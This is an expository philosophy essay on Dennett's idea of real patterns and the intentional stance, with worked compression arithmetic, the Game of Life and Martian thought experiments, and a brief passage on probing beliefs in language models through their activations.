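# Real patterns and the reality of belief, from Dennett and Fodor to features inside neural networks

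## What is in dispute when people ask whether beliefs are real?

In the philosophy of mind, a person believes something if they take it to be true, even when they aren't thinking about it. Most beliefs are ordinary, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what kind of state a belief is. Some hold that it is a definite thing inside the head, which a good enough brain science could find. Others hold that talk of beliefs describes and predicts what people do, and that it can be true of someone more or less regardless of how the inside of their head is arranged. A few expect science to conclude that nobody has ever believed anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career defending a version of the second view, and his most persistent opponent was Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the first.

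Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A is an attitude and P is a sentence stating the claim. If Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and someone else doubts or fears it, they have different attitudes to the same claim. Philosophers call the claim a proposition. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, so a German speaker who believes that *Schnee ist weiss* and an English speaker who believes that snow is white have the same belief.

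Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs, desires and intentions. If a woman boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes a string of phone calls, we can make sense of these acts together by saying that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Many philosophers think that people who reason this way use a rough theory whose rules they rarely spell out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example that someone who wants X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y will, barring certain conditions, tend to do Y.

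In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) put prediction at the centre of folk psychology. He granted that people also use it to sympathise with each other and to organise their memories, but he thought that all of this depends on being able to tell roughly what others will do next. The philosopher R. A. Sharpe objected, with examples from Proust, that other people often interest us because they are unpredictable. Dennett agreed, but replied that a surprise is interesting only against a background of routine behaviour that everyone expected.

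### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Folk psychology is one method of prediction among several. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three methods, which he called stances, and applied each to the same chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. If they notice that the computer is unplugged, they can predict that nothing will happen when a player types in a move. In principle, they could also predict the machine's reply to any move by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the printer struck the paper, but in practice nobody could do the calculations.

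In the design stance, people predict what a thing will do by assuming that it has a certain design and will work as designed, without working through its physics. A programmer who has a machine's program can follow the instructions to find its next move without knowing what the switches are made of. People do the same when they trust an alarm clock to ring at the hour set on the dial. The method also works for hearts and kidneys, which have functions even though no engineer designed them.

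The intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict, without ever having seen its program, that it will not take a certain knight, because it "knows" that doing so would lead to the loss of its rook and it does not "want" that. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981), which gives this example, also describes the method in three steps. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and finally predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

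The rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. This credits people with too much, since they forget things and make mistakes. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as the evidence requires. A false belief then needs its own explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes what Jones told him may be right that Jones said it and that Jones is usually reliable.

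Predicting a machine's behaviour without using physics saves an enormous amount of work but adds risk. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks down. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also when the machine works as built but its builders gave it a poor strategy. The intentional stance also doesn't usually single out one move in chess, though Dennett estimates that it typically rules out about ninety per cent of the legal ones.

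None of this settles whether the computer has beliefs. In 1971 Dennett dismissed the question. His definition required only that one can predict the machine by ascribing beliefs to it, and he treated whether to do so as a practical choice. Readers understandably concluded that he considered beliefs a convenient fiction. Ten years later he took a firmer position, writing that if the strategy yields many reliable predictions about something, that thing is a believer in the fullest sense. Anyone is free to adopt the strategy or not, he argued, but how well it works is an objective matter.

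### Realism, instrumentalism and eliminativism

A realist about belief holds that beliefs exist and determine whether it is true to say that someone believes something. Dennett described the simplest version of this view in order to disagree with it. In that version, having a belief is like having a virus. Observers may guess from the symptoms that someone is infected, but whether the virus is present is a fact about the inside of the body, and a laboratory test could show that the guess is wrong.

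Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs. Its defenders compare folk psychology with older theories that scientists rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the cases of light and demons. When physicists learned that light is electromagnetic radiation, people still accepted that light exists but revised their view of some of its properties. Demons were judged not to exist, because nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit. Eliminativists expect beliefs to be rejected as demons were, which is partly a forecast about neuroscience and could turn out wrong.

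Instrumentalism is the view that belief talk is useful for prediction and need not describe anything real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a hard version from a soft one. The hard instrumentalist agrees with the eliminativist that beliefs do not exist, but recommends that people keep talking about them. The soft instrumentalist says that beliefs are real, but in a weaker sense than people usually suppose, much as the equator is real. There is no physical line running through the Congo, but it is still true that the country lies on the equator.

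The encyclopedia classifies Dennett's 1991 article as soft instrumentalism. Dennett used the term "mild realism", but he ended the article by declining to say whether his view was a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism, because he thought the view was clearer than either label. A comparison he had used for years helps explain why he didn't consider this evasive.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

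Dennett proposed that beliefs are abstract objects, roughly like centres of gravity. A body's centre of gravity is the point through which its whole weight can be treated as acting. It has no size or mass of its own, and cutting the body open will not reveal it. In a ring, it lies in the empty middle. Yet we can use it to work out whether a loaded lorry will tip over on a bend. If beliefs are like this, a surgeon's failure to find one in the brain would not be evidence that it doesn't exist.

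Critics attacked the comparison with centres of gravity from opposite directions, and Dennett opens his 1991 article by quoting two of them. Peter Smith, reviewing Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* in 1988, took centres of gravity to be useful fictions. He wrote that it is strictly false that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon involves two point masses, though the assumption is good enough for many calculations. Fred Dretske, in a commentary from the same year, said he was a realist about centres of gravity. He pointed out that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but that the resultant of those pulls is a force that acts through a point, and he saw nothing fictional about that.

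The two criticisms don't quite cancel out, although Dennett joked that they did and that his analogy must therefore have been exactly right. Smith's complaint went beyond the status of centres of gravity. A simplification stands in for a more accurate account, which physics can supply in the case of the Moon. But Dennett thought that talk of beliefs picked out a pattern in what people do that a purely physical description would miss. He did not think it was a rough version of a more accurate account that would come from neuroscience. If centres of gravity are approximations, they are a poor model for beliefs as Dennett understood them, and he needed another way of saying what beliefs are. He half conceded this when he added that, on a pessimistic reading, "more needs to be said".

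Dennett began by changing the question. He asked readers to consider the centre of population of the United States, the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and as many to the east as to the west. With a few conventions, such as measuring each person from the navel, this point is as precisely defined as any centre of gravity. It moves as people travel, and he doubted that any science had a use for it. He then offered a sillier example, "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he ever lost.

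The lost sock centre and the Earth's centre of gravity are both abstract objects, so a philosopher must accept both or reject both. Deciding whether abstract objects exist therefore cannot explain why physicists use the centre of gravity and ignore the sock centre. Dennett called this the metaphysical path and left it alone. He followed the scientific path, asking which abstract objects are good ones, worth learning about and using. Centres of gravity qualify because they help to represent real forces clearly, while lost sock centres represent nothing that anyone needs to know.

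If "good" only means "useful to us", then changing the question concedes the argument to the instrumentalist, who said all along that belief talk was useful. Dennett was aware of this problem. He wrote that centres of gravity are real because they are "(somehow)" good abstract objects, and he spent the rest of the article trying to replace the "somehow" with the idea of a real pattern, which is roughly a regularity that lets one describe some data in fewer bits than an item-by-item record would take. He said he aimed only to show that an intermediate view of belief is quite possibly right, since a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler things.

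### Five positions on one pattern

If folk psychology successfully predicts what people do, its success must depend on some order in the world. Dennett ranked five philosophers from most to least realist by where they think that order lies.

Fodor, the "industrial-strength" realist, holds that beliefs are concrete structures in the brain, written in a language of thought, an inner code of sentence-like symbols. Without such structures, he thinks, the pattern that people see in one another's behaviour would not show that beliefs are real. Donald Davidson, a "regular-strength" realist, finds the pattern in observable behaviour, including speech, as an interpreter would make sense of it. He thinks two good interpretations of one person may differ, but only as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature do. Dennett, a mild realist, agrees with Davidson about where the pattern is,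 but thinks two interpretations could predict different actions and do about equally well over the long run, with no deeper fact about which gives the person's real beliefs. Richard Rorty, whose view is milder than mild, places the pattern only in the eyes of the beholders. On Dennett's reading, he might say that folk psychology seems successful because its users encourage each other. Paul Churchland, the eliminative materialist, denies that there are beliefs. He admires the predictive record of folk psychology but expects neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that people will abandon the old one.

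Dennett wrote these descriptions of his rivals to present his own position favorably, and his description of Rorty is the most awkward. He says that all five philosophers accept folk psychology as a highly reliable predictor, but then imagines Rorty treating that reliability as something like a shared illusion. The descriptions do show that Fodor and Churchland are both making predictions about what will be found inside the head. Dennett thought both predictions went well beyond the evidence, and in 1991 there was little prospect of settling them, because nobody could observe the workings of a living brain in nearly enough detail.

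With language models, researchers can examine the internal states directly. A language model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights, that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, using the surrounding text. The numbers it computes at one layer for one piece of input are called an activation. Researchers can record activations, test what information they carry, and alter them to see how the output changes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe experiments that erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, after which the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This finding is about grammar, which is far from belief, but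 it shows how a claim about what is inside a model can be tested directly. The old range of positions on belief has reappeared in the debate about language models. Some people call it a category error to ascribe beliefs to a language model, while others think that coherent, apparently rational conversation justifies the ascription without any examination of the model's internal states. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers between these positions look for an internal state that tracks the truth, stays consistent and guides what the model writes, and judge that current methods have not yet reliably measured one.

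## What makes a pattern in data real?

Dennett explained what he meant by a real pattern with an example that doesn't involve minds. He used a picture of six small rectangles, which he called frames and labelled A to F. Each frame has ten rows of ninety black or white dots. The same program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row. Without interference, this gives five black squares with white squares between them, a pattern Dennett named bar code.

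He also had the program print some dots in the wrong colour, more or less at random, and he called these errors noise. In frame D about 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, and the squares are nearly perfect. In A and C 25 per cent are wrong, and the squares look speckled but are still visible. In F it is 50 per cent, so each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and nobody can see any squares. Dennett told readers they would have to take his word that F came from the same program.

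Dennett resisted saying that bar code is present in all six frames just because of how he made them. Nobody can find it in F, and he thought a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, so we should be suspicious of the phrase "indiscernible pattern". He wanted a test that depends on the dots and ignores how they got there.

Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, gives a further reason to ignore the history of the frames. He distinguishes noise that corrupts an originally clean signal from noise that is there from the start, such as the hiss on a sound recording. Dennett made his frames by adding noise to a clean pattern, but Brons argues that the analogy works only if we treat them as data that came to us already noisy. If we already knew that a clean pattern lay underneath, there would be little point in asking whether it was really there.

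### Compression as the test

Dennett's test comes from the problem of sending a frame to someone who can't see it. The sender can always go through the dots one by one, saying whether each is black or white. This description, called the bit map, takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits in all, and it works equally well for any frame, including pure static.

The sender can describe frame D more briefly as ten rows of ninety dots, ten black followed by ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. With a sensible code, this description takes far fewer than 900 bits and still lets the receiver rebuild the frame exactly. Dennett counts a pattern as real if any such shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

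He got the criterion by reversing a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. On Chaitin's definition, a series of numbers is random if the shortest program that produces it has about as many bits as the series. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, illustrate the idea with two lists of a million binary digits. One records the tosses of a fair coin, and no program much shorter than the list can produce it. The other alternates between 0 and 1, and a short program can produce it by printing "01" half a million times. The definition applies to the list and not to the coin, so if a fair coin happened to land heads and tails alternately a million times, the result would not count as random.

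A sender could transmit any of the six frames by its existing name, such as "F", in three bits at most, but Dennett pointed out in a footnote that this helps only a receiver who already has a copy of frame F filed under that letter. Naming the frames moves the information into the receiver's files without reducing it. A general system would need a name for every frame that anyone might want to send. There are 2^900 possible frames of 900 dots, so if the names are binary numbers, the longest will have 900 digits, the same length as the bit map.

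The same sort of counting shows that real patterns are rare. There are fewer than 2^890 programs shorter than 890 bits, and each can print at most one frame. So fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^900 possible frames has a description that saves more than ten bits. Almost every arrangement of 900 dots is static, and a frame that we can describe in 100 bits is very rare. This makes the criterion much less permissive than it may sound. However, Dennett's wording counts a saving of even one bit, while Chaitin's "about" leaves some margin.

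### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. In these terms, a string has a pattern if its Kolmogorov complexity is less than its length.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, but the complexity of a string in any two general-purpose languages differs by at most a constant. This is because a program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator's length is the same however long the string is. For a string of a billion digits, the choice of language therefore hardly matters.

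The choice of language can matter a great deal for a frame of 900 dots, since a translator between languages may itself take up thousands of bits. A language could even be designed to print frame F from a single character, which would bring back the trick with names. Suñé and Martínez discuss this worry and agree with the philosopher Steve Petersen, who concluded that the bias becomes negligible if the reference machine, the computer on which the programs run, is small enough. That seems a fair answer when the saving is large, as in frame D. When a description is only a few bits shorter than the bit map, whether the pattern is real may depend on the choice of language.

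A second difficulty is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (2016) gives the usual argument. If such a program existed, we could use it in a second program that goes through all the strings of a million digits in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million. This second program would be short, but it would print a string that, by definition, no short program can print. So the first program can't exist.

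Anyone who finds a short description of the data has proved that there is a pattern, but there is no general method for proving that there isn't one. So when Dennett says that a real pattern is discernible in principle, he can't mean that a known procedure would always find it.

Frame F illustrates this well because its noise wasn't truly random. Dennett's program chose the wrong dots with a pseudo-random number generator, a small subroutine whose output looks random but follows from a rule and a starting number. He acknowledged in a footnote that anyone with a description of the subroutine could reproduce its whole output. So one could describe F by saying "print bar code, then change the dots that this subroutine picks". If that description takes fewer than 900 bits, then strictly by the criterion F has a real pattern, and bar code is part of it. Dennett claimed only that describing F as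 bar code with a list of exceptions saves no bits, which is correct. Brons used real random numbers when he recreated the frames for his article, so his version of F almost certainly has no such short description.

### What the exceptions cost

Kolmogorov complexity assigns a single number to a whole string and doesn't separate the pattern from the noise. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield note in *Computational Mechanics* that, among other well-known difficulties, the measure requires exact reproduction and makes no allowance for noise or error. The shortest program for frame A would be long, and most of it would specify which dots are wrong.

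A two-part code describes data by stating a pattern and then stating what the pattern gets wrong. The combined length of the two parts is the description length. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, writes it as L(M) + L(D|M), where M is the model, or pattern, and D is the data. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, description length can be calculated or approximated once we fix a coding scheme and a class of patterns. The minimum description length principle is to choose the pattern with the smallest total.

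Gładziejewski's example is the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. One candidate pattern is "01" written eight times. It takes 2 bits to state but gets ten digits wrong, so if we add one bit for each error, the total is 12. Another candidate is "01101111" written twice. It takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string takes 16 bits and leaves no errors. The second candidate is the best of the three because its total is lowest.

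The list omits a better pattern. The string is exactly "01101110" written twice, a description that takes 8 bits and makes no errors. The principle selects the best of the patterns somebody has thought of, so it can miss a better one in the data. Gładziejewski also counts only one bit per error to keep the example simple, but specifying which of 16 digits is wrong takes 4 bits. At 4 bits per error, the winning candidate takes 16 bits, as many as copying out the string.

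The same problem affects Dennett's frames. A dot's number can be anything from 1 to 900, so it takes about 10 bits to name one exception. But if both sides know roughly how common errors are, they can use a more efficient code. Imagine going through the frame and reporting "right" or "wrong" for each dot. At 1 per cent noise, nearly every report is "right", so an ideal code spends only about 0.014 bits on each "right" and saves its longer signals, of about 6.6 bits, for the rare "wrong". (A code can use a fraction of a bit per dot by handling many dots together.) The average cost per dot is the binary entropy of the noise rate p:

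H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

We can't do much better than this for truly random noise. *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* notes that the Kolmogorov complexity of almost any output of a suitable random process approaches the entropy of the process as the output gets longer. Not counting the bits that describe the bar code pattern itself, listing the exceptions among 900 dots takes the following number of bits.

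| Noise rate | Expected wrong dots | Bits with an ideal code | Bits if we list each wrong dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,250 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 2,970 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |

Dennett wrote as though the sender would list the exceptions, and said that the descriptions of the other frames would be proportionally longer than D's. But once noise reaches about 10 per cent, a list is no shorter than the bit map. For A and C it would take 2,250 bits, two and a half times the bit map, even though anyone can see the squares in them. He also said that the description of F would on average be trivially longer than the bit map. That is right for an ideal code, but a list would be five times as long as the bit map. His criterion still holds, because it requires only that some description be shorter than the bit map, and A and C each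 have one.

Most of the waste in a list of dots comes from recording their order, which doesn't matter. Suñé and Martínez describe a two-part code that avoids this. The sender first describes a set of strings that includes the data, then gives the data's position in a numbered list of that set. For frame D, the set might contain every frame that differs from bar code in exactly nine dots. There are about 10^21 of these, so 70 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Suñé and Martínez report that, with the best choice of set, such a code is as short as the best code of any kind, give or take a constant.

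Stating the pattern also takes bits. If it takes 30 bits to state bar code, the descriptions of A and C each come to about 760 bits, which is still a saving, but F's comes to 930, which is not. The saving disappears at about 39 per cent noise. Beyond that, bar code is no longer a real pattern in a frame of this size, even though a very patient observer could still do slightly better than chance by betting on it.

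The size of the frame matters because the 30 bits are needed only once, however many dots there are. At 45 per cent noise, bar code saves less than a hundredth of a bit per dot, so it would need just over 4,000 dots, or nearly five frames, to save 30 bits. Dennett described each frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of data. Bar code could therefore fail his test in one window and pass it in the wider world, even though the same process prints the dots. This complicates the question of whether a pattern is real "in some data", and he didn't discuss it.

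### Patterns that nobody sees

The philosopher of science Tyler Millhouse illustrated the same effect with image files. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six of his checkerboard images, each noisier than the one before. Each file is 65 KB uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB respectively. Dennett's criterion gives a yes or a no, but the amount a file shrinks also measures how much pattern there is.

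File sizes like these show only what one compression method can find. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram describes a set of pictures that all the standard methods fail to compress. Those methods handle repetition and nested shapes well, but not much else. Yet each picture is the output of a very short program called a cellular automaton, which fills in a grid of cells by applying a simple rule over and over. By Dennett's criterion, then, the pictures are full of pattern. A compressor's failure to shrink a file is therefore weak evidence that the file is random.

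Human vision is also a limited compression method. Dennett thought we see the squares so readily because our visual system has built-in detectors for edges and brightness. To show how much our ability to see the pattern depends on the format, he imagined splitting the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and writing each group as a hexadecimal digit (0 to 9 or A to F). He said one would be hard pressed to tell the result from a random series.

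This is a poor example, because the pattern would still be fairly obvious. If black is 1 and white is 0, a clean frame begins FFC00FFC00FFC00FFC00, and the whole frame uses only four of the sixteen digits. Bar code repeats every twenty dots within a row, and twenty is a multiple of four, so the groups line up with the squares much better than Dennett supposed. Even if a tenth of the dots were wrong, more than half of the digits would be F or 0, compared with one in eight in a random series.

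The point he wanted to make is still a good one, and Aames (2021) has a better example of it in *Real Pattern Emergence*. If we convert an image of a human face into binary digits, pixel by pixel, nobody looking at the digits will see a face. But the pattern is still there, since a program can turn the digits back into the image. Creatures with different senses might see the pattern at once.

Seeing a pattern can depend on knowledge as well as eyesight. Dennett cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's work on chess players. Experts can glance at a position from a real game and recall it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. The experts see something in the real position that novices miss, and it was there before either group looked. Dennett compares this with reading. Someone who knows English can easily remember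 a sentence about a frightened cat, but would struggle to remember the same letters jumbled.

These examples explain how Dennett can say both that patterns are tied to observers and that they exist whether or not anyone notices them. Observers notice different patterns depending on their senses, training and interests, but whether a shorter description of the data exists depends only on the data and the language used to describe it. So his remark that an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction amounts to saying that something isn't a pattern if no possible observer could use it to shorten a description.

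### How much noise to tolerate

So far the aim has been to send an exact copy, but often people don't want one. Dennett distinguished three attitudes to the noise in a frame. Someone who cares about every detail describes A as bar code with dots 7, 8, 11 and so on as exceptions. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where it falls, calls it bar code with 25 per cent noise, and so counts A and C as the same pattern. Someone who doesn't care about the noise just calls it bar code. A copy-editor goes further and removes the noise by correcting the spelling mistakes in a manuscript.

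Brons applies this to beliefs. Suppose Hanako believes that John drives a Toyota and also knows the car is green. We could report her belief with or without the colour, and both reports may be true. In Brons's view, what she believes is always more detailed than any report of it, because her idea of John comes from everything she remembers about him. Whether we can leave a detail out depends on why we are describing her belief.

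But the shorter descriptions raise a problem for the criterion, because only the first of the three lets the receiver rebuild frame A. If we drop that requirement, short descriptions are easy to produce, and "all black" is even shorter than "bar code". "Bar code" is the better description because it takes less information to correct. On a clean frame it needs no corrections, while "all black" gets 400 of the 900 dots wrong, and even an ideal code needs about 892 bits to fix them. So someone who says "bar code" and ignores the noise still relies on the fact that the full description, including the exceptions, would be shorter than the bit map.

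### Jones and Brown place their bets

Dennett also describes two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as bar code with as much noise as in frame E, and accepts a lot of errors. Brown has noticed some regularity in the errors that Jones puts down to chance. He uses a much more complicated pattern that includes predictions of when bar code will fail, and he expects to be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both allow for their errors when deciding which odds to accept, and both get rich.

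Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his own pattern were an illusion, and that he can place many more bets than Brown in the same time because Brown has to work very hard for each prediction.

Suppose Jones is wrong 33 per cent of the time and both men bet £1 per dot at even odds. Over a hundred bets, Jones can expect to make £34 and Brown £90, so Jones can expect to earn more than Brown if he places at least eight bets for every three of Brown's.

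Brown compares better with Jones if we count bits instead of pounds. Over 900 dots, Jones's exceptions take about 823 bits to encode and Brown's about 258. Brown's description is therefore shorter overall if his pattern takes less than 565 bits more to state than Jones's, and over a long enough series it will be shorter however many bits the pattern takes. By minimum description length, we would then choose Brown's pattern. But Dennett's criterion requires only a description shorter than the bit map, and both patterns qualify. Description length also leaves out the time and effort of using a pattern, which is what Jones was talking about. Gładziejewski similarly says that the shortest description needn't be the best for a particular agent, who must weigh how much detail it loses, how well it predicts, and how much effort it takes to use.

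Dennett thought evolution and culture had made most of these choices for us, by shaping our senses and everyday concepts. He borrowed an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who observed that an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists make similar choices deliberately. Engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for most calculations, and economists sometimes treat people in a market as perfectly rational and perfectly informed, knowing that some of their predictions will fail.

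In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview about a new book that reprints Dennett's article, Millhouse rejects the common conclusion from such cases that scientific models are useful fictions. He thinks the idea of real patterns helps to explain how we can still learn something about reality from an imperfect or idealised model. Jones makes the same argument for bar code when he points to his winnings. The winnings show that his success isn't luck, but they come from predicting new dots, and a description can fit the old dots well without predicting new ones well.

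It is also easier to accept both patterns in this story than it will be to accept rival interpretations of people's beliefs. Brown's pattern contains Jones's, since it is the bar code plus an account of the errors, so they agree about the squares and differ only over how much of the error is worth predicting. When two interpretations of one person's beliefs compete, neither has to contain the other.

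## How can a belief attribution be objective without a sentence in the head?

Anyone can look at frame A and see the squares, but nobody sees a belief in that way. To get from dots to people, Dennett used an example that lies between them, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Despite the name, nobody plays it to win. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, that changes in steps. What happens to a cell depends only on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

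- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step.
- In every other case, the cell is off at the next step.

If three cells in a row are on and all the cells around them are off, each end cell has one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and one step later it will be a row again.

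That rule is the only physical law in the Life world. Anyone who knows which cells are on now can work out every later state exactly, and nothing is hidden. So if two people disagree about what is really there on the grid, no further discovery about the cells will settle it.

A glider is a group of five cells that reappears in the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, but someone who thinks of the glider as a moving object can predict, without applying the rule once, that it will be a hundred cells further along after 400 steps. When a glider runs into an eater, another small pattern, the eater destroys it within four steps and then returns to its original shape. Predictions about gliders and eaters can fail where cell-by-cell calculation wouldn't, because stray debris can break either pattern.

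One could build a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any computer program, from such parts. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing one would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Dennett asked readers to imagine a machine of this size running a program that plays chess against itself.

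There are three ways to predict its next move. The first is to apply the rule to every cell. Dennett put the number of steps per move at a few hundred thousand. At 300,000 steps, the rule must be applied three billion billion times, which would take about 95 years on a computer that applied it a billion times a second. The second way is to ignore the cells and follow the Turing machine's symbols and internal states, which means working through the chess program by hand. The third is to look at the position on the board and ask what a good player would do. This takes seconds, but the prediction will be wrong if the program plays badly. It also requires knowing which streams of gliders stand for which moves, and Dennett compared working that out to a codebreaker's work on a new cipher text.

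Dennett called the saving "compression", but it isn't quite the same as the saving in bits that he had used to define a real pattern. The starting grid and the rule already fix every later state, and knowing that the machine plays chess does little to shorten that description. The chess interpretation saves calculation and most of the information needed to start predicting. A chess position takes about 250 bits to write down, compared with ten trillion for the grid. But the interpretation predicts only the move and leaves out nearly everything about the cells.

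Dennett thought we simplify predictions this much every day. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck. It would be hopeless to work this out by tracing the light from the brick to their eyes and the signals from their eyes to their muscles.

### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that if the intentional stance is only a way around our limited powers of calculation, a cleverer observer might have no use for it. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains why this is awkward for Dennett. One could predict a lectern's behaviour by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett says the lectern is not a believer, because we learn nothing new by treating it as one. But the Martians could say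 the same about us, and we would then be believers relative to one another but not relative to them.

In *True Believers*, Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would be like a mechanic who knew every detail of one spark plug but didn't realise that a different kind would work in the same socket.

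In his second case, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after they overhear Mrs Gardner tell her husband by telephone to pick up some wine on the way home, since he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the intersection, so the correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian. The human's prediction works because the husband will adjust to most of what happens on the way. If one shop is shut, he will probably try another.

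Dennett admitted that the story is flawed, because a Martian who bets against a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs. He thought that any being able to observe, theorise and communicate must take the intentional stance, at least towards itself.

Dennett's reply is stronger on explanation than on prediction. The Martians could in principle predict any single event without the stance. They could even calculate what would follow from each of a billion different finger movements, and find that the market ended up the same every time. But to say what those movements had in common, they would need something very like the stance, because they would have to group them as ways of ordering 500 shares, which is the pattern Dennett accused them of missing.

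### Order without an orderly process

None of this shows what produces the pattern. On Dennett's reading, Fodor thinks that people's behaviour is orderly because the brain contains a clean version of the same order, which slips and distractions partly hide. Dennett had made the bar code frames this way, by printing perfect squares and adding noise. He agreed that data often arise like this but denied that they must, and made another set of frames to show the alternative.

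For these he began with a blur. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced centres and thinned out gradually between them, with no edges anywhere. He then applied a simple procedure over and over, which picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. If a fraction p of the dots in a column are black, and we treat the dots as independent, the chance that at least two out of three are black is

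3p² − 2p³

In a column that is 70 per cent black, this comes to 78 per cent. Putting each result back into the formula gives 88 and then 96 per cent. A column that starts at 30 per cent black falls to 22, 12 and then 4 per cent. So fairly sharp bars emerge, even though nothing in the process specified where a bar should begin or end.

Edges in the first kind of frame almost always fall exactly on every tenth column, while edges in the second kind are more often off by one column, so someone who examined enough frames could work out which process had made them. Dennett claimed that, even with good evidence about the process, it can still be reasonable to describe both kinds as bar code and predict accordingly.

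Dennett and Paul Churchland thought that language does for beliefs roughly what the majority vote does for the dots. Brain activity is complicated and continuous, but people have to report it in separate words, which makes it look more definite than it is. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and is asked how many. People answer questions almost as silly all the time, and once they have answered, they have an interest in getting exactly what they said. This can make it seem as if the exact sentence was in their heads all along.

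The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar point about Aristotle's practical syllogism, which sets out an action as the conclusion of an argument. A simple example is "I want milk, the shop sells milk, so I'll go to the shop." Anscombe thought it was usually absurd to read such a syllogism as a record of what went through someone's mind. She wrote that it is interesting because it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

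Dennett appealed to selection to explain how the order could get there. Planets follow regular paths because of the laws of physics, and a clerk may follow a procedure by reading it in a manual. He thought philosophers had neglected a third case, in which something follows a rule because the rule is good and designs that broke it did worse. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but those principles aren't written anywhere in the bird. Similarly, evolution and learning could produce a brain that mostly does what a rational agent would do, without the brain containing the rules of rationality.

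This shows that orderly behaviour doesn't require inner sentences, but it doesn't show that there are none. In 1981 Dennett said that a real pattern in people's behaviour was confirmed beyond serious doubt, and that a matching pattern inside the brain was a separate hypothesis. He even expected some loose version of the language of thought to turn out to be correct.

Dennett thought that belief requires a great deal of internal organisation, but that the organisation needn't be divided into one part per belief. A thermostat has a state that we might call the belief that the room is too cold, but if we connected it to different equipment, the same state could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagined improving the device bit by bit, so that it could recognise shivering people, infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and buy its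 own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another job that the same machinery could do. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, though others remain possible in principle.

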